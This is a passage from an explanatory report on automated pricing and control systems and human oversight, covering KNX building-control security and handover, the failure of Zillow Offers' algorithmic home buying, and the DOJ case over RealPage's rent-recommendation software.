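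Some devices don't support keys, and *Security analysis of the KNX smart building protocol*, by Küppers, Schuba and colleagues, reported a high-risk weakness in the keys themselves. A newer version of the standard, KNX Secure, adds encryption, and the KNX Association's *What makes KNX the secure solution for your smart building?* counts more than 1,000 certified devices. KNX Secure is a good choice for a new building, but an owner with several hundred working devices of the older kind might face a bill like the one the German firm was trying to avoid.

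Taking the controls off the public internet would do more to prevent these attacks than anything in the table. KNXtoday's *KNX Provides the Tools so Installers can Prevent Cyber Attacks* (2021) says owners can easily avoid such attacks if nobody can reach the installation directly. For anyone who needs remote access, it recommends a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users. The attackers in the German case came in through an unprotected internet connection, so this would very probably have kept them out. It would not stop somebody inside the building, because physical access to a device is enough to lock it, according to CISA.

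The advice to keep building controls off the internet is simple, but it is often unclear who should follow it. ABB says the operator is responsible. DIVD (2022), a Dutch group that warns the owners of exposed systems, advised them to contact their installers. Eberstaller observes that the remedy is obvious to security experts, but electricians set these systems up. In a second building that Limes Security dealt with, the owners believed the attackers had used a gateway, a device that links the controls to another network. Builders had installed it temporarily during construction. Somebody should have removed it at handover but forgot, and an owner is unlikely to close a connection that the building's drawings don't show.

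Installers already have guidance on handover. The KNX Association's *Checklist for increased security and privacy in KNX installations* requires the installer to give the customer a copy of the project file, but lists this under data protection, where someone concerned with maintenance might not look. It also includes a check that the installer has documented and handed over the network settings. In CISA's advisory, the association recommends giving the owner the key as part of the project documentation. An owner who wants to rely on any of this should write it into the contract.

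Installers have reasons not to hand over the file. A firm that keeps the only copy is hard to replace, and one that shares it may be blamed if someone else changes a setting and the heating stops. Simon Buddle, an installer and consultant, argues that firms eventually have to hand over the files or lose money or their reputation, so they should include them in the operating documents from the start. Buyers can help by agreeing that the installer is not liable for devices that other people have reprogrammed.

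The contract should also require a test, since an owner without the software can't tell a complete file from a useless one. Before the last payment, an engineer from another firm could open the file, compare it with the drawings and reprogram one device on each floor with the recorded key. This might take a day. The owner would then keep one copy of the key and the files off site, where the installer can't access it, and ask for a new set after every change.

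## Zillow Offers: buying homes on an algorithm's price

Zillow Offers was a business run by Zillow, an American property website, that bought, renovated and resold homes. Unlike the owners of the KNX buildings, who lost control because they could not get into their own devices, Zillow had full access to the software that priced the homes. It also employed pricing experts who could correct the software's figures but, according to later accounts, told them in early 2021 to stop. Zillow closed the business that November, having paid too much for thousands of homes.

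### From an estimate to an offer

Zillow launched the Zestimate, a free automated valuation model (AVM), in 2006. It attracted visitors to Zillow's website, which earned most of its money from estate agents' advertising. In 2018 Zillow followed two younger companies, Opendoor and Offerpad, into "iBuying", in which a homeowner enters details online and receives a cash offer based on an algorithm.

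*When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case for business students, and Bloomberg Businessweek describe Zillow's early process. The algorithm produced a price, local estate agents worked out their own, and Zillow compared the two. A team in Seattle then vetted the offer. If the seller accepted, a renovation team estimated the cost of repairs and Zillow subtracted it from the final bid. After the purchase, contractors did the work and Zillow listed the home at a higher price.

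People could change the price several times before the purchase. Afterwards, they could decide only how much to spend on the home and what price to ask for it, and neither decision could recover much of the overpayment if the offer had been too high.

Zillow reduced these checks in stages. After Rich Barton became chief executive in 2019, it cut back the work of its agents and vetting team to send offers faster. In early 2021 it began a programme called Project Ketchup. Gudigantala and Mehrotra say that Zillow then prevented its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's values and asked them to stop questioning those values. It sometimes added many thousands of dollars to the algorithm's price to win over a seller, a practice staff called "offer calibration". It also cut its fee to 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at Opendoor.

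Accounts differ on how far Zillow automated its pricing. An unnamed person familiar with the company told The Real Deal (*Humans vs machines*) that Zillow still used pricing specialists, and occasionally agents, to resolve discrepancies and find comparable homes.

### The Zestimate and the purchase price

Bloomberg Businessweek distinguishes the Zestimate from Zillow's home-buying software, whose prices insiders called "Zprices", although news reports often said that the Zestimate set Zillow's offers. The Zestimate estimates what a home would sell for today, but Zillow Offers had to predict its price after renovation. Zillow (2021) said on the call announcing the closure that it had needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Under Project Ketchup, however, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as the cash offer for some homes.

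The Zestimate's published accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would work for this purpose. Zillow's 2021 annual report (*Form 10-K*) gives a median error of 2.65 per cent for homes on the market and 7.26 per cent for other homes. The first figure is lower partly because the model can use the seller's asking price. Zillow told Fortune (2022) that most of the homes it bought were not yet listed, so the second figure is more relevant. On a $400,000 home, that error is about $29,000, and half of the estimates for such homes would be off by more. Both figures compare the sale price with the Zestimate on the day of sale, so neither measures the accuracy of a forecast made months earlier.

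### What happened in 2021

Barton had set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, which required about 15,000 homes a quarter. Zillow bought 4,162 homes in all of 2020, when the pandemic interrupted buying.

In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast. Its offers were too low, and it bought fewer homes than it wanted. A person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg Businessweek that Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter. Its rival Redfin had started making more cautious offers in March.

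| 2021 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | Under 1,903 | 3,805 | 9,680 | Roughly 8,000 |
| Homes sold | 1,965 | 2,086 | 3,032 | 8,353 |
| Revenue from homes | $704m | $777m | $1,186m | $3,348m |
| Gross profit after write-downs | $60m | $70m | −$237m | $16m |

Three entries are deductions. First-quarter sales are the year's total of 15,436 minus sales in the other three quarters. First-quarter purchases were less than half of second-quarter purchases, according to Gudigantala and Mehrotra. Fourth-quarter purchases are inferred from the stock of unsold homes, which stayed at about 10,000 according to a shareholder letter (Zillow, 2022).

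In the third quarter, Zillow bought 6,648 more homes than it sold, which roughly tripled the number it owned. The median time between purchase and resale also rose, from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days in October, according to Bloomberg's analysis of property records. Each extra week cost Zillow interest, tax and insurance, and its loan agreements limited how many homes it could keep for more than six months.

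On 18 October, Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts that year, and blamed a lack of capacity to renovate and process homes. But it was already listing many homes for less than it had paid. Analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets found that two-thirds of the listings they examined were below the purchase price, by 4.5 per cent on average. One home that Fortune followed cost Zillow $350,000. Zillow listed it at $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000 before the costs of holding and selling it.

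A Bank of America review of more than 300 of Zillow's listings also found heavy overpayment in some cities. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied an average rise of 27 per cent a year since each home's previous sale, while local prices had risen 6 per cent a year over five years (Fortune, 2021). This comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment, because the five-year average includes calmer years before the boom.

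On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business. Profits on completed sales had shown little sign of trouble. Without the write-down of unsold homes, the business would have made a gross profit of about $67 million in the third quarter, close to the second quarter's $70 million. A manager who looked only at those sales would have thought the business was healthy while Zillow was buying thousands more homes at bad prices. Comparing each unsold home's purchase price with a new estimate of its resale price would have revealed the problem sooner, as long as the estimate did not come from the model that had set the offer.

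### What the loss figures measure

Press reports gave several figures for Zillow's loss, most of which were correct but measured different things. A write-down is an accounting entry that lowers the recorded value of homes a company expects to sell for less than they cost.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $304m | Write-down of homes in the third quarter |
| $328m | The whole company's net loss in that quarter |
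| $381m | The home-buying division's loss in that quarter, before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs |
| $421m or $422m | The same division's loss in that quarter before tax |
| $569m | The most Zillow expected to write down over the third and fourth quarters |
| $408m | What it wrote down in the whole of 2021 |
| $881m | The division's loss before tax for 2021 |

Michigan Public (2021) reported that the programme lost about $304 million in the third quarter, but Zillow (2021) describes this figure as a write-down. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) puts the division's loss at $422 million and RealTrends (2021) puts it at $421 million, a difference that is probably due to rounding. RealTrends also counts 3,036 homes sold in that quarter, while Michigan Public and the teaching case give 3,032.

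Zillow said it would cut a quarter of its workforce, but estimates of the job losses differ because they start from different staff numbers. RealTrends uses 1,605, a quarter of the 6,420 employees Zillow had in June. Zillow hired 2,500 people in the first nine months of the year, an increase of 45 per cent, which implies about 8,050 employees by the end of September. A quarter of that is about 2,000, the number in GeekWire and Bloomberg Businessweek.

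The teaching case contains two errors. One passage gives the second quarter's 2,086 sales as the third quarter's. The case also gives two figures for the fall in Zillow's stock-market value in the week of the closure, 37 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another. The Real Deal's figure of 32 per cent for that week suggests that the lower number is right.

### Why an accurate estimate can still lose money

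A buyer can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose a company offers

offer = V + e

where V is the home's true value and e is the error in the estimate. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of $20,000. If sellers know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value, the company buys a home only when e is positive. Its average overpayment is the average of the upper half of the bell curve:

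σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × $20,000 ≈ $16,000

The homes that the model undervalued would have balanced the ones it overvalued, but their owners turned the offers down. Buying more homes does not help, because owners of undervalued homes turn down the offers in every batch. Economists call this adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a case summary from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, lists it as one possible reason for the failure.

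Fees and the value sellers place on convenience change the result. A seller may accept less than the home's full value to avoid an agent's commission and weeks of viewings. If the fee is f and the convenience is worth c to the seller, the seller accepts when the error e is greater than f − c. The company's average overpayment is then the average of the errors above that point, minus f. The table applies this to a home worth $400,000, before repairs and the costs of holding and reselling it.

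| Fee | Value of convenience | Sellers who accept | Average result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | $16,000 loss |
| 5% ($20,000) | None | 16% | $10,500 loss |
| 5% ($20,000) | $20,000 | 50% | $4,000 gain |
| 5%, with each offer raised by $10,000 | $20,000 | 69% | $200 loss |
| 1% ($4,000) | $20,000 | 79% | $3,400 loss |

A fee alone does not solve the problem, because the only sellers who still accept are those whose homes were overvalued the most. The business does better if sellers value convenience, but cutting the fee from 5 to 1 per cent turns a small gain into a loss on many more homes. Zillow cut its fee and raised some of its offers. In this example, either change alone would eliminate the margin.

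Real sellers do not know exactly what their homes are worth. If the seller's own estimate has an independent error with standard deviation τ, the overpayment without fees becomes

σ² / √(σ² + τ²) × √(2/π)

With τ also at $20,000, the overpayment is about $11,300. The seller's error may not be independent of Zillow's, because many sellers look up the Zestimate. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overpayment falls to about $8,000. A seller who has to move next week and would accept any reasonable offer causes no selection effect.

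Selection alone can't explain the timing of Zillow's losses, because it would have raised costs in every quarter. But rising home prices can hide its effect. A $400,000 home that gains 1.5 per cent a month is worth about $18,000 more after three months, enough to cover a $16,000 overpayment. When prices rise more slowly, the overpayment becomes a loss. Measuring the effect at Zillow would require a record of the offers that sellers refused as well as those they accepted.

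### Forecasts, targets and renovation delays

Barton blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said in a statement "far exceeds what we anticipated". According to GeekWire, he also told investors that Zillow could not rely on the model to estimate how much capital it would need to raise and risk.

Whether the pricing errors share a cause matters more here than how large they are on individual homes. Leaving selection effects aside, independent errors of $20,000 across 9,680 homes would largely cancel out, and the average error would typically be about $200 per home. But a forecast that is 5 per cent too high for the whole market pushes the price of every home in the same direction. On 9,680 homes at $400,000 each, that would cost about $194 million.

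Zillow's record partly supports Barton. Its forecasts were too low in the spring and too high by the autumn. In November it expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but it wrote down only $93 million because resale prices held up better than it had feared. Misjudging its losses by that much within two months gave Zillow good reason to doubt its forecasts.

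Gudigantala and Mehrotra put more weight on the growth target. Other iBuyers faced the same market in 2021, but none tried to grow as fast or lost as much. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources, who included current and former employees, also said that faulty code and bad data did not cause the business to fail. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, told analysts that "we needed to increase our acquisition pace". The company made that decision while its pricing model was failing to keep up with the market.

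The two explanations are compatible. The forecasts were wrong, and the growth target determined how many homes Zillow bought based on them. The third-quarter write-down came to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. If Zillow had bought only 3,805 homes, as in the second quarter, the same loss per home would have added up to about $120 million instead of $304 million. Zillow would probably have lost less per home too, because it would not have needed to offer sellers as much.

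The effect of limiting pricing experts is harder to assess because nobody has published a list of the offers they wanted to lower and the eventual resale prices. Human review had not made the business profitable earlier. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report that Zillow lost money on the average home from early 2019 to the third quarter of 2020, when people had more say, though by then it was already reducing their role. Still, asking experts to stop questioning the figures removed one of the few checks that could have worked before a purchase. Staff who notice an error need permission to act on it, which is also an issue with RealPage's software for recommending rents.

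Krechevsky (2021), in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, reports third-quarter revenue from homes of $1.2 billion, against an expected $1.45 billion, and attributes the shortfall mainly to limits on renovation and resale capacity. A nationwide shortage of contractors delayed renovations, but overpaying for homes also contributed. Once Zillow realised it had overpaid, it cut its renovation budgets, and some contractors then put its projects last or stopped working for it.

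However, the delays do not account for most of the loss. Holding costs and interest in the home-buying division were about $126 million in 2021, less than a third of the write-downs. In the fourth quarter, contractors completed 39 per cent more renovations than in the third, and Zillow sold 8,353 homes instead of the 5,000 it had forecast. It still lost an average of $24,738 on each home before interest. Part of that loss may be due to delay, since some of the homes had waited a long time, but clearing the backlog did not reduce what Zillow had paid for them.

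### Rivals that kept human review

RedfinNow, Redfin's home-buying business, had specialists review the comparable sales behind every offer, and its licensed inspectors visited every home. Orchard, which lent money against the value of customers' existing homes, used automated valuation for about 70 per cent of the process. People did the rest and stepped in when there were too few comparable homes. Orchard's chief executive, Court Cunningham, told The Real Deal that the system had to distinguish high-confidence valuations from low-confidence ones. DeepMind's cooling controller similarly rejected settings on which its ten networks disagreed. Opendoor said it hired property professionals for its pricing teams, and Offerpad referred to "local market expertise" without giving details.

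Review can pay for itself even if it improves the estimates only a little. Suppose an inspection reduces the standard error from $20,000 to $15,000. With well-informed sellers and no fee, the average overpayment falls from $16,000 to $12,000. If each review costs $100 and the company makes ten offers for every home it buys, it spends $1,000 to save $4,000. These costs are invented, but each review would have to cost more than $400 before the company lost money on it. The harder problem is finding enough reviewers when purchases more than double in three months.

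Human review did not protect these companies from a later downturn. Redfin announced in November 2022 that it would close RedfinNow, and Opendoor reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for that year, more than Zillow's home-buying division had lost in 2021. A specialist can spot a damp basement or a bad comparison, but is unlikely to know where mortgage rates will be in four months. Redfin's caution in March 2021 was a decision about how much risk to take across the whole market, and reviewing individual homes could not replace that decision. The companies also differed in experience, fees and speed of growth, so the effect of human review cannot be isolated by comparing their results.

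### When prices follow the estimate

An automated valuation model (AVM) can also influence the prices that people use to judge it. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, collecting each home's Zillow page roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021.

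To test whether Zestimates influence prices, the researchers used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. Each time, Zestimates shifted suddenly while the homes stayed the same. Comparing Zestimates with prices alone would not have shown any influence, because a good house has a high estimate and a high price anyway.

When a home's Zestimate was 1 per cent higher before listing, the seller asked 0.733 per cent more. Among listings within about a month of each algorithm change, the effect was 0.579 per cent. Buyers responded less. With the asking price held constant, a Zestimate that was 1 per cent higher after listing raised the sale price by 0.081 per cent. This result is less certain because it comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. When the researchers left out the June change, the effect fell to 0.054 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

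Prices also influence the Zestimate. Once a home is listed, its Zestimate moves towards the asking price, and after the sale it moves towards the sale price. Those prices then feed into the estimates for similar homes. An error could in principle spread from one home's estimate to those of its neighbours and back, growing each time.

Fu and colleagues found that errors in Zillow's price estimates, called Zestimates, fade over time. In a simulation of 10,000 similar homes, they raised every Zestimate by 20 per cent on average. Asking and sale prices jumped, then fell quickly and returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. The error faded because each step in the pricing process passed on only part of it, and averaging over many homes diluted individual mistakes. They also compared postcode areas where the first weeks of the pandemic had pushed sale prices unexpectedly up with areas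 where they had pushed prices unexpectedly down. Asking prices in the two groups differed by 4 to 5 per cent between May and August 2020, but by September the gap was no longer statistically significant.

This is reassuring for the housing market but less so for a company that resells homes within three months, since it could buy and sell a home while the error lasted. The simulation also gives the asking price no direct effect on the sale price. If buyers negotiate down from a high asking price, errors would fade more slowly than in the simulation. The study does not examine Zillow's own purchases, and its data ends before the buying surge of 2021.

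Feedback also makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose a home's true value is V, the estimate is Z, and the sale price P moves a fraction k of the way towards the estimate:

P = V + k × (Z − V)

The error that anyone can measure afterwards is

Z − P = (1 − k) × (Z − V)

If a $400,000 home has an estimate of $440,000, the true error is $40,000. With k at 0.081, the measured error is about $36,800, close to the true error. But if sale prices followed the estimate as closely as asking prices do, with k at 0.733, the measured error would be only about $10,700. The study does not establish that sale prices do this, but the true k could be higher than 0.081 because that figure leaves out any effect that passes through the asking price.

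When the company that makes the estimate also buys the home, k can reach 1. If Zillow valued a home at $440,000 and paid that amount, the public record would show a sale that matched the estimate. Unless Zillow excluded its own purchases from the data, its model could then use that sale to value the house next door. An independent valuer who had not seen the estimate would provide a better check, but she would also have to find comparable homes that Zillow had not bought.

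## RealPage: rent recommendations and the power to refuse them

RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. It let property managers refuse the recommendations, whereas Zillow told its pricing experts to stop changing its software's figures. But the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage made refusing a recommendation much harder than accepting one. The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. RealPage later settled without admitting the allegations.

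The most detailed public account of the software is the department's amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025). It quotes RealPage's staff and training material at length, but the government's lawyers chose those quotations to support their case, and the quotations were never tested at trial.

### How the software produced a rent

RealPage sells three pricing products. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of them, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, drew on competing landlords' confidential data, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The data came from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied mainly on data that landlords entered themselves. The allegations about refusing recommendations concern AIRM and YieldStar.

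The software first priced each floor plan, a group of similar flats such as a building's one-bedroom units. Every night AIRM forecast how many flats would fall vacant and how many people would apply. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent. It could also do so when leasing was on target but competitors' rents were changing. To set the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, again using competitors' data. In its 2024 announcement of the lawsuit, the Department of Justice quoted a RealPage executive who told a landlord that such data could show where the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

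Each morning a property manager saw the recommended rent for every floor plan. She could also open a chart of the lowest and highest rents in the local market, with her own floor plan marked on it. The software never recommended a rent below the bottom of that range, but it could go above the top. The chart could help her judge whether a rent was unusual, but it didn't let her check the competitors' leases behind the range, so she would have had trouble finding an error in them.

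Once the manager had entered a floor-plan rent, the software priced each flat. For example, it might start from $2,000, add $60 for a good view and subtract $30 because the flat had stood empty for a month. If too many leases in the building were already due to end in twelve months, it might add $25 to the price of a twelve-month lease. The tenant would see $2,055 for twelve months and $2,030 for eleven.

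The Justice Department alleges that this last adjustment could only raise rents, and that for many landlords it also used data on when competitors' leases would end. A manager working for one of these landlords could override every floor-plan recommendation and still charge rents influenced by competitors' data. She might reasonably have thought she had rejected all of the software's advice.

### How a manager refused

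Managers could accept a recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. They could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one by one and give "specific business commentary" each time. RealPage told them that the reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as renovation work in the building, and not just a preference for another price.

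A pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee, then reviewed the refusal. Managers were supposed to finish by 9:30 a.m., and within an hour the adviser approved the rents that both had agreed on. If the adviser disagreed with the manager, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was typically the manager's boss. Landlords could use their own employees as advisers, but only after those employees had taken RealPage's course and passed its written exam.

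Refusing recommendations could take much more effort than accepting them. Suppose a manager has 12 floor plans and needs four minutes to explain each refusal. Refusing all 12 recommendations would take 48 minutes, plus any discussion with the adviser, compared with a few seconds to accept them all. One customer complained to RealPage that the design was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

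Reviewing managers' refusals can be reasonable. A manager who meets tenants every day may keep rents low to avoid awkward conversations, and one RealPage customer valued the review because it stopped managers acting on emotion. Written reasons can also reveal a recurring fault in the model. But managers did not have to explain why they accepted a recommendation, so the records would contain little about bad recommendations that nobody questioned.

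The rule about acceptable reasons was a bigger problem. A manager can cite a fact missing from the model's data, such as roadworks outside the building. But if she thinks the model's estimate of demand is wrong, her only evidence may be that people at several viewings said the rent was too high. If she can't refuse on that basis, her review will catch missing information but not errors in the model itself.

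### Automatic acceptance

Managers did not need to review every recommendation, because both products could accept rents automatically within set limits. The default limits were a change of 3 per cent in a day and 8 per cent in a week. A landlord could change these limits or switch off automatic acceptance. If a recommendation exceeded the limit, a setting called partial auto-accept moved the rent as far as the limit allowed. With a daily limit of 4 per cent, for example, a recommended increase of 5 per cent raised the rent by 4 per cent.

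According to the complaint, RealPage's internal guidance told staff to confirm that automatic acceptance was on when they set up a new customer. Its training material described building trust until customers would let the feature run "with very wide parameters". If a landlord did not want the feature, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of zero, so that it would accept no changes. The advisers would then only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

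Like the hotel controller's limit on valve movements, the default limits restrict how fast a rent can change but not how far. At 8 per cent a week, a $2,000 rent could reach about $2,720 in four weeks without anyone approving it. Tenants would probably stop applying long before then, and the software would respond. But if a fault in the data hid the drop in applications, the limits would not stop the increases. A landlord could prevent this by capping the total change since a person last reviewed the rent.

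In its public response to the settlement, reported in REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, RealPage emphasised that the settlement brought resolution and clarity for its customers and the industry, but it did not address these features in detail. The best evidence in RealPage's favour is in the complaint itself, which reports that managers often did not charge the recommended rent.

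### What the acceptance rates count

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final floor-plan rent was within 1 per cent of it. The Justice Department used a wider margin and found much higher acceptance rates. The acceptance rate using the 1 per cent margin covers new leases across the country from January 2017 to June 2023.

| Margin | Rents that count as accepting a $2,000 recommendation | Published rate |
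|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

By RealPage's definition of acceptance, managers departed from the recommendation at least half the time, which suggests they did not simply accept whatever the software proposed. The department argues that this definition leaves out managers who moved part of the way toward the recommended rent. A RealPage employee also thought the gap between the recommended and final rents was a better measure of the software's influence than the number of acceptances.

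However, a refusal can count as an acceptance at the wider margins. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040. A manager who ignores it and leaves the rent unchanged is about 2 per cent below the recommendation, so she counts as accepting it at both the 2.5 and the 5 per cent margins. If most recommended changes are small, a manager who never looks at the software could have an acceptance rate above 85 per cent at the widest margin, so the department's highest figure is weak evidence of the software's influence.

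A better measure would take the previous rent into account:

a = (final rent − previous rent) / (recommended rent − previous rent)

A manager who adopts the whole recommended change scores 1, and one who keeps the old rent scores 0. If she raises the rent from $2,000 to $2,030 when the software recommends $2,040, she scores 0.75. This score does not prove that the software influenced her, because she might have chosen $2,030 anyway. To find out, a landlord could ask some managers to write down a rent before they see the recommendation.

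RealPage's narrow definition can also understate the software's influence, because partial changes add up. Suppose the rent is $2,000, the software recommends $2,100 every day, and the manager raises the rent by half the remaining difference each day. She charges $2,050, then $2,075, then $2,087.50. The first two days count as refusals, but after three days she has made seven-eighths of the recommended increase.

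### Ten recommendations

None of the published rates separates rents that a manager considered from rents that the software accepted automatically. Suppose a landlord has ten floor plans in two buildings, all priced at $2,000 yesterday. Partial auto-accept is on in the first building, with a daily limit of 3 per cent, and off in the second.

| What happened | Floor plans | Recommended rent | Final rent | Gap |
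|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software accepted the full change | 3 | $2,040 | $2,040 | 0% |
| Software stopped at the daily limit | 2 | $2,100 | $2,060 | 1.9% |
| Manager approved in bulk without looking | 2 | $2,040 | $2,040 | 0% |
| Manager checked and agreed | 1 | $2,040 | $2,040 | 0% |
| Manager checked and kept the old rent | 1 | $2,040 | $2,000 | 2.0% |
| Manager checked and cut the rent | 1 | $2,100 | $1,980 | 5.7% |

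The same ten decisions produce very different rates:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final rent within 1% of the recommendation | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Final rent within 2.5% | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Rent moved all or part of the way to the recommendation | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| A person examined the recommendation and agreed | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Acceptances among recommendations that a person examined | 1 of 3 (33%) |

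The manager in this example is sceptical of the software and rejects two of the three recommendations she examines. But she examines so few that the software sets most of the rents. A landlord who wants to know whether staff depend too much on the software should start by counting how many recommendations they examine, which acceptance, as RealPage defines it, does not measure.

### The effect on rents and occupancy

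Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data by hand on which management companies had adopted this kind of software for *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the main economic study of it. They combined the data with the rents and occupancy of individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. In their slides for a February 2026 conference, they put RealPage's share of the market at more than 80 per cent.

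The software helped managers respond to the market. Buildings that used it had lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* reported that users cut rents faster than other landlords in downturns. During recoveries, areas where more landlords used the software had higher average rents and lower occupancy. A manager who overrides a recommended rent cut in a downturn may therefore harm both her tenants and her employer.

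Higher rents in a recovery could mean that the software forecasts demand well, or that it helps competing landlords coordinate. To tell which, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose flats, then compared assumptions about how landlords set rents. The assumption that users of the same software maximised their combined profit fitted the data better.

An invented example shows why counting landlords' profits together leads to higher rents. A landlord with 100 flats is considering a $25 monthly rent increase that would drive away two tenants, each worth $1,500 a month in profit. The increase would bring in $2,450 from the other 98 tenants but lose $3,000, so the landlord would be worse off. Now suppose one of the two tenants would move to a competitor that uses the same software. If the two landlords' profits are counted together, the loss is only $1,500 and the increase is profitable.

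Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month on 4.2 million flats, or about $1.26 billion a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That total implies about 4.5 million flats, so the two estimates differ mostly in the cost per flat. They also cover different years, and both depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged without coordination.

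The $25 figure is so small because apartment buildings are usually almost full, according to a PYMNTS article that draws on work by other economists, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. In the example above, a full competitor could not take the departing tenant, so the landlords would gain nothing by coordinating. A landlord acting alone may also leave a flat empty in the hope of a higher rent later, so low occupancy does not prove coordination. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the effect of collusion from that of better information, since shared data can change rents even if each landlord acts independently.

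None of this research measures how well managers understood the advice. Calder-Wang and Kim's data covers adoption, rents and occupancy, but not how managers handled the recommendations each morning. The data would show the same rent whether a manager studied a recommendation and agreed with it or accepted everything to meet the 9:30 deadline. Landlords could also have coordinated through the software while knowing exactly what it was doing, which would have harmed renters without any over-dependence.

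### The settlement

Competition law requires landlords to set their rents independently. If competing landlords follow recommendations that draw on one another's confidential data, their rents can move together even if the landlords never speak to each other. Refusing a recommendation is one way for a landlord to act on its own judgment. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which sets out the settlement the government and RealPage proposed on 24 November, therefore covers both the data and the software's design.

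| Feature | Before, according to the complaint | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each recommendation | Included competitors' confidential data | The landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training models | Included competitors' confidential data | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Limits on automatic acceptance | 3% a day and 8% a week by default | Each user must set them |
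| Local market range | Recommendations could go above it but not below | Users can allow recommendations to go equally far in both directions |
| Refusing a recommendation | Required a written reason and a review | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede it |
| Encouraging acceptance | Advisers pressed landlords to accept | RealPage may not reward customers for accepting, or staff for persuading them |

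One exception applies to a building with less than two years of its own data. If its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. Pricing advisers may still discuss rents with individual customers, but they may use only public data or the customer's own data.

The data terms should make errors easier to detect. Most of the figures behind a recommendation will now be ones the landlord already has or can look up, so a manager can check whether the software has the right number of vacant flats and the right advertised rents for competitors. She still can't easily work out how the trained models turn those figures into a rent.

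The terms on refusal protect landlords from pressure by RealPage, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the rents. A landlord can set its automatic limits at 20 per cent and never look at a recommendation. The settlement also allows landlords to record in the software why they refused a recommendation, and these terms don't appear to stop a landlord from requiring its staff to justify every refusal. A landlord that wants written reasons could also ask for them on a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting is not always the easier choice.

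Acceptance rates from before and after the settlement will be hard to compare because both the recommendations and the rules for refusing them have changed. A landlord could learn more from a small trial in which managers had to give reasons for refusals in half of the landlord's buildings but not in the others. The difference in refusal rates would show how much the extra work discourages managers from refusing.

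A court-appointed monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The government can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that it carries no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In a court filing that July, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as already entered. The state was still pursuing its own case when the judge approved the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

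Renters separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a Tennessee court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation. The defendants who settled deny all wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Neither the federal settlement nor these settlements decided whether RealPage had made its recommendations unfairly hard to refuse.

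## Rules for valuers and lenders who use automated tools

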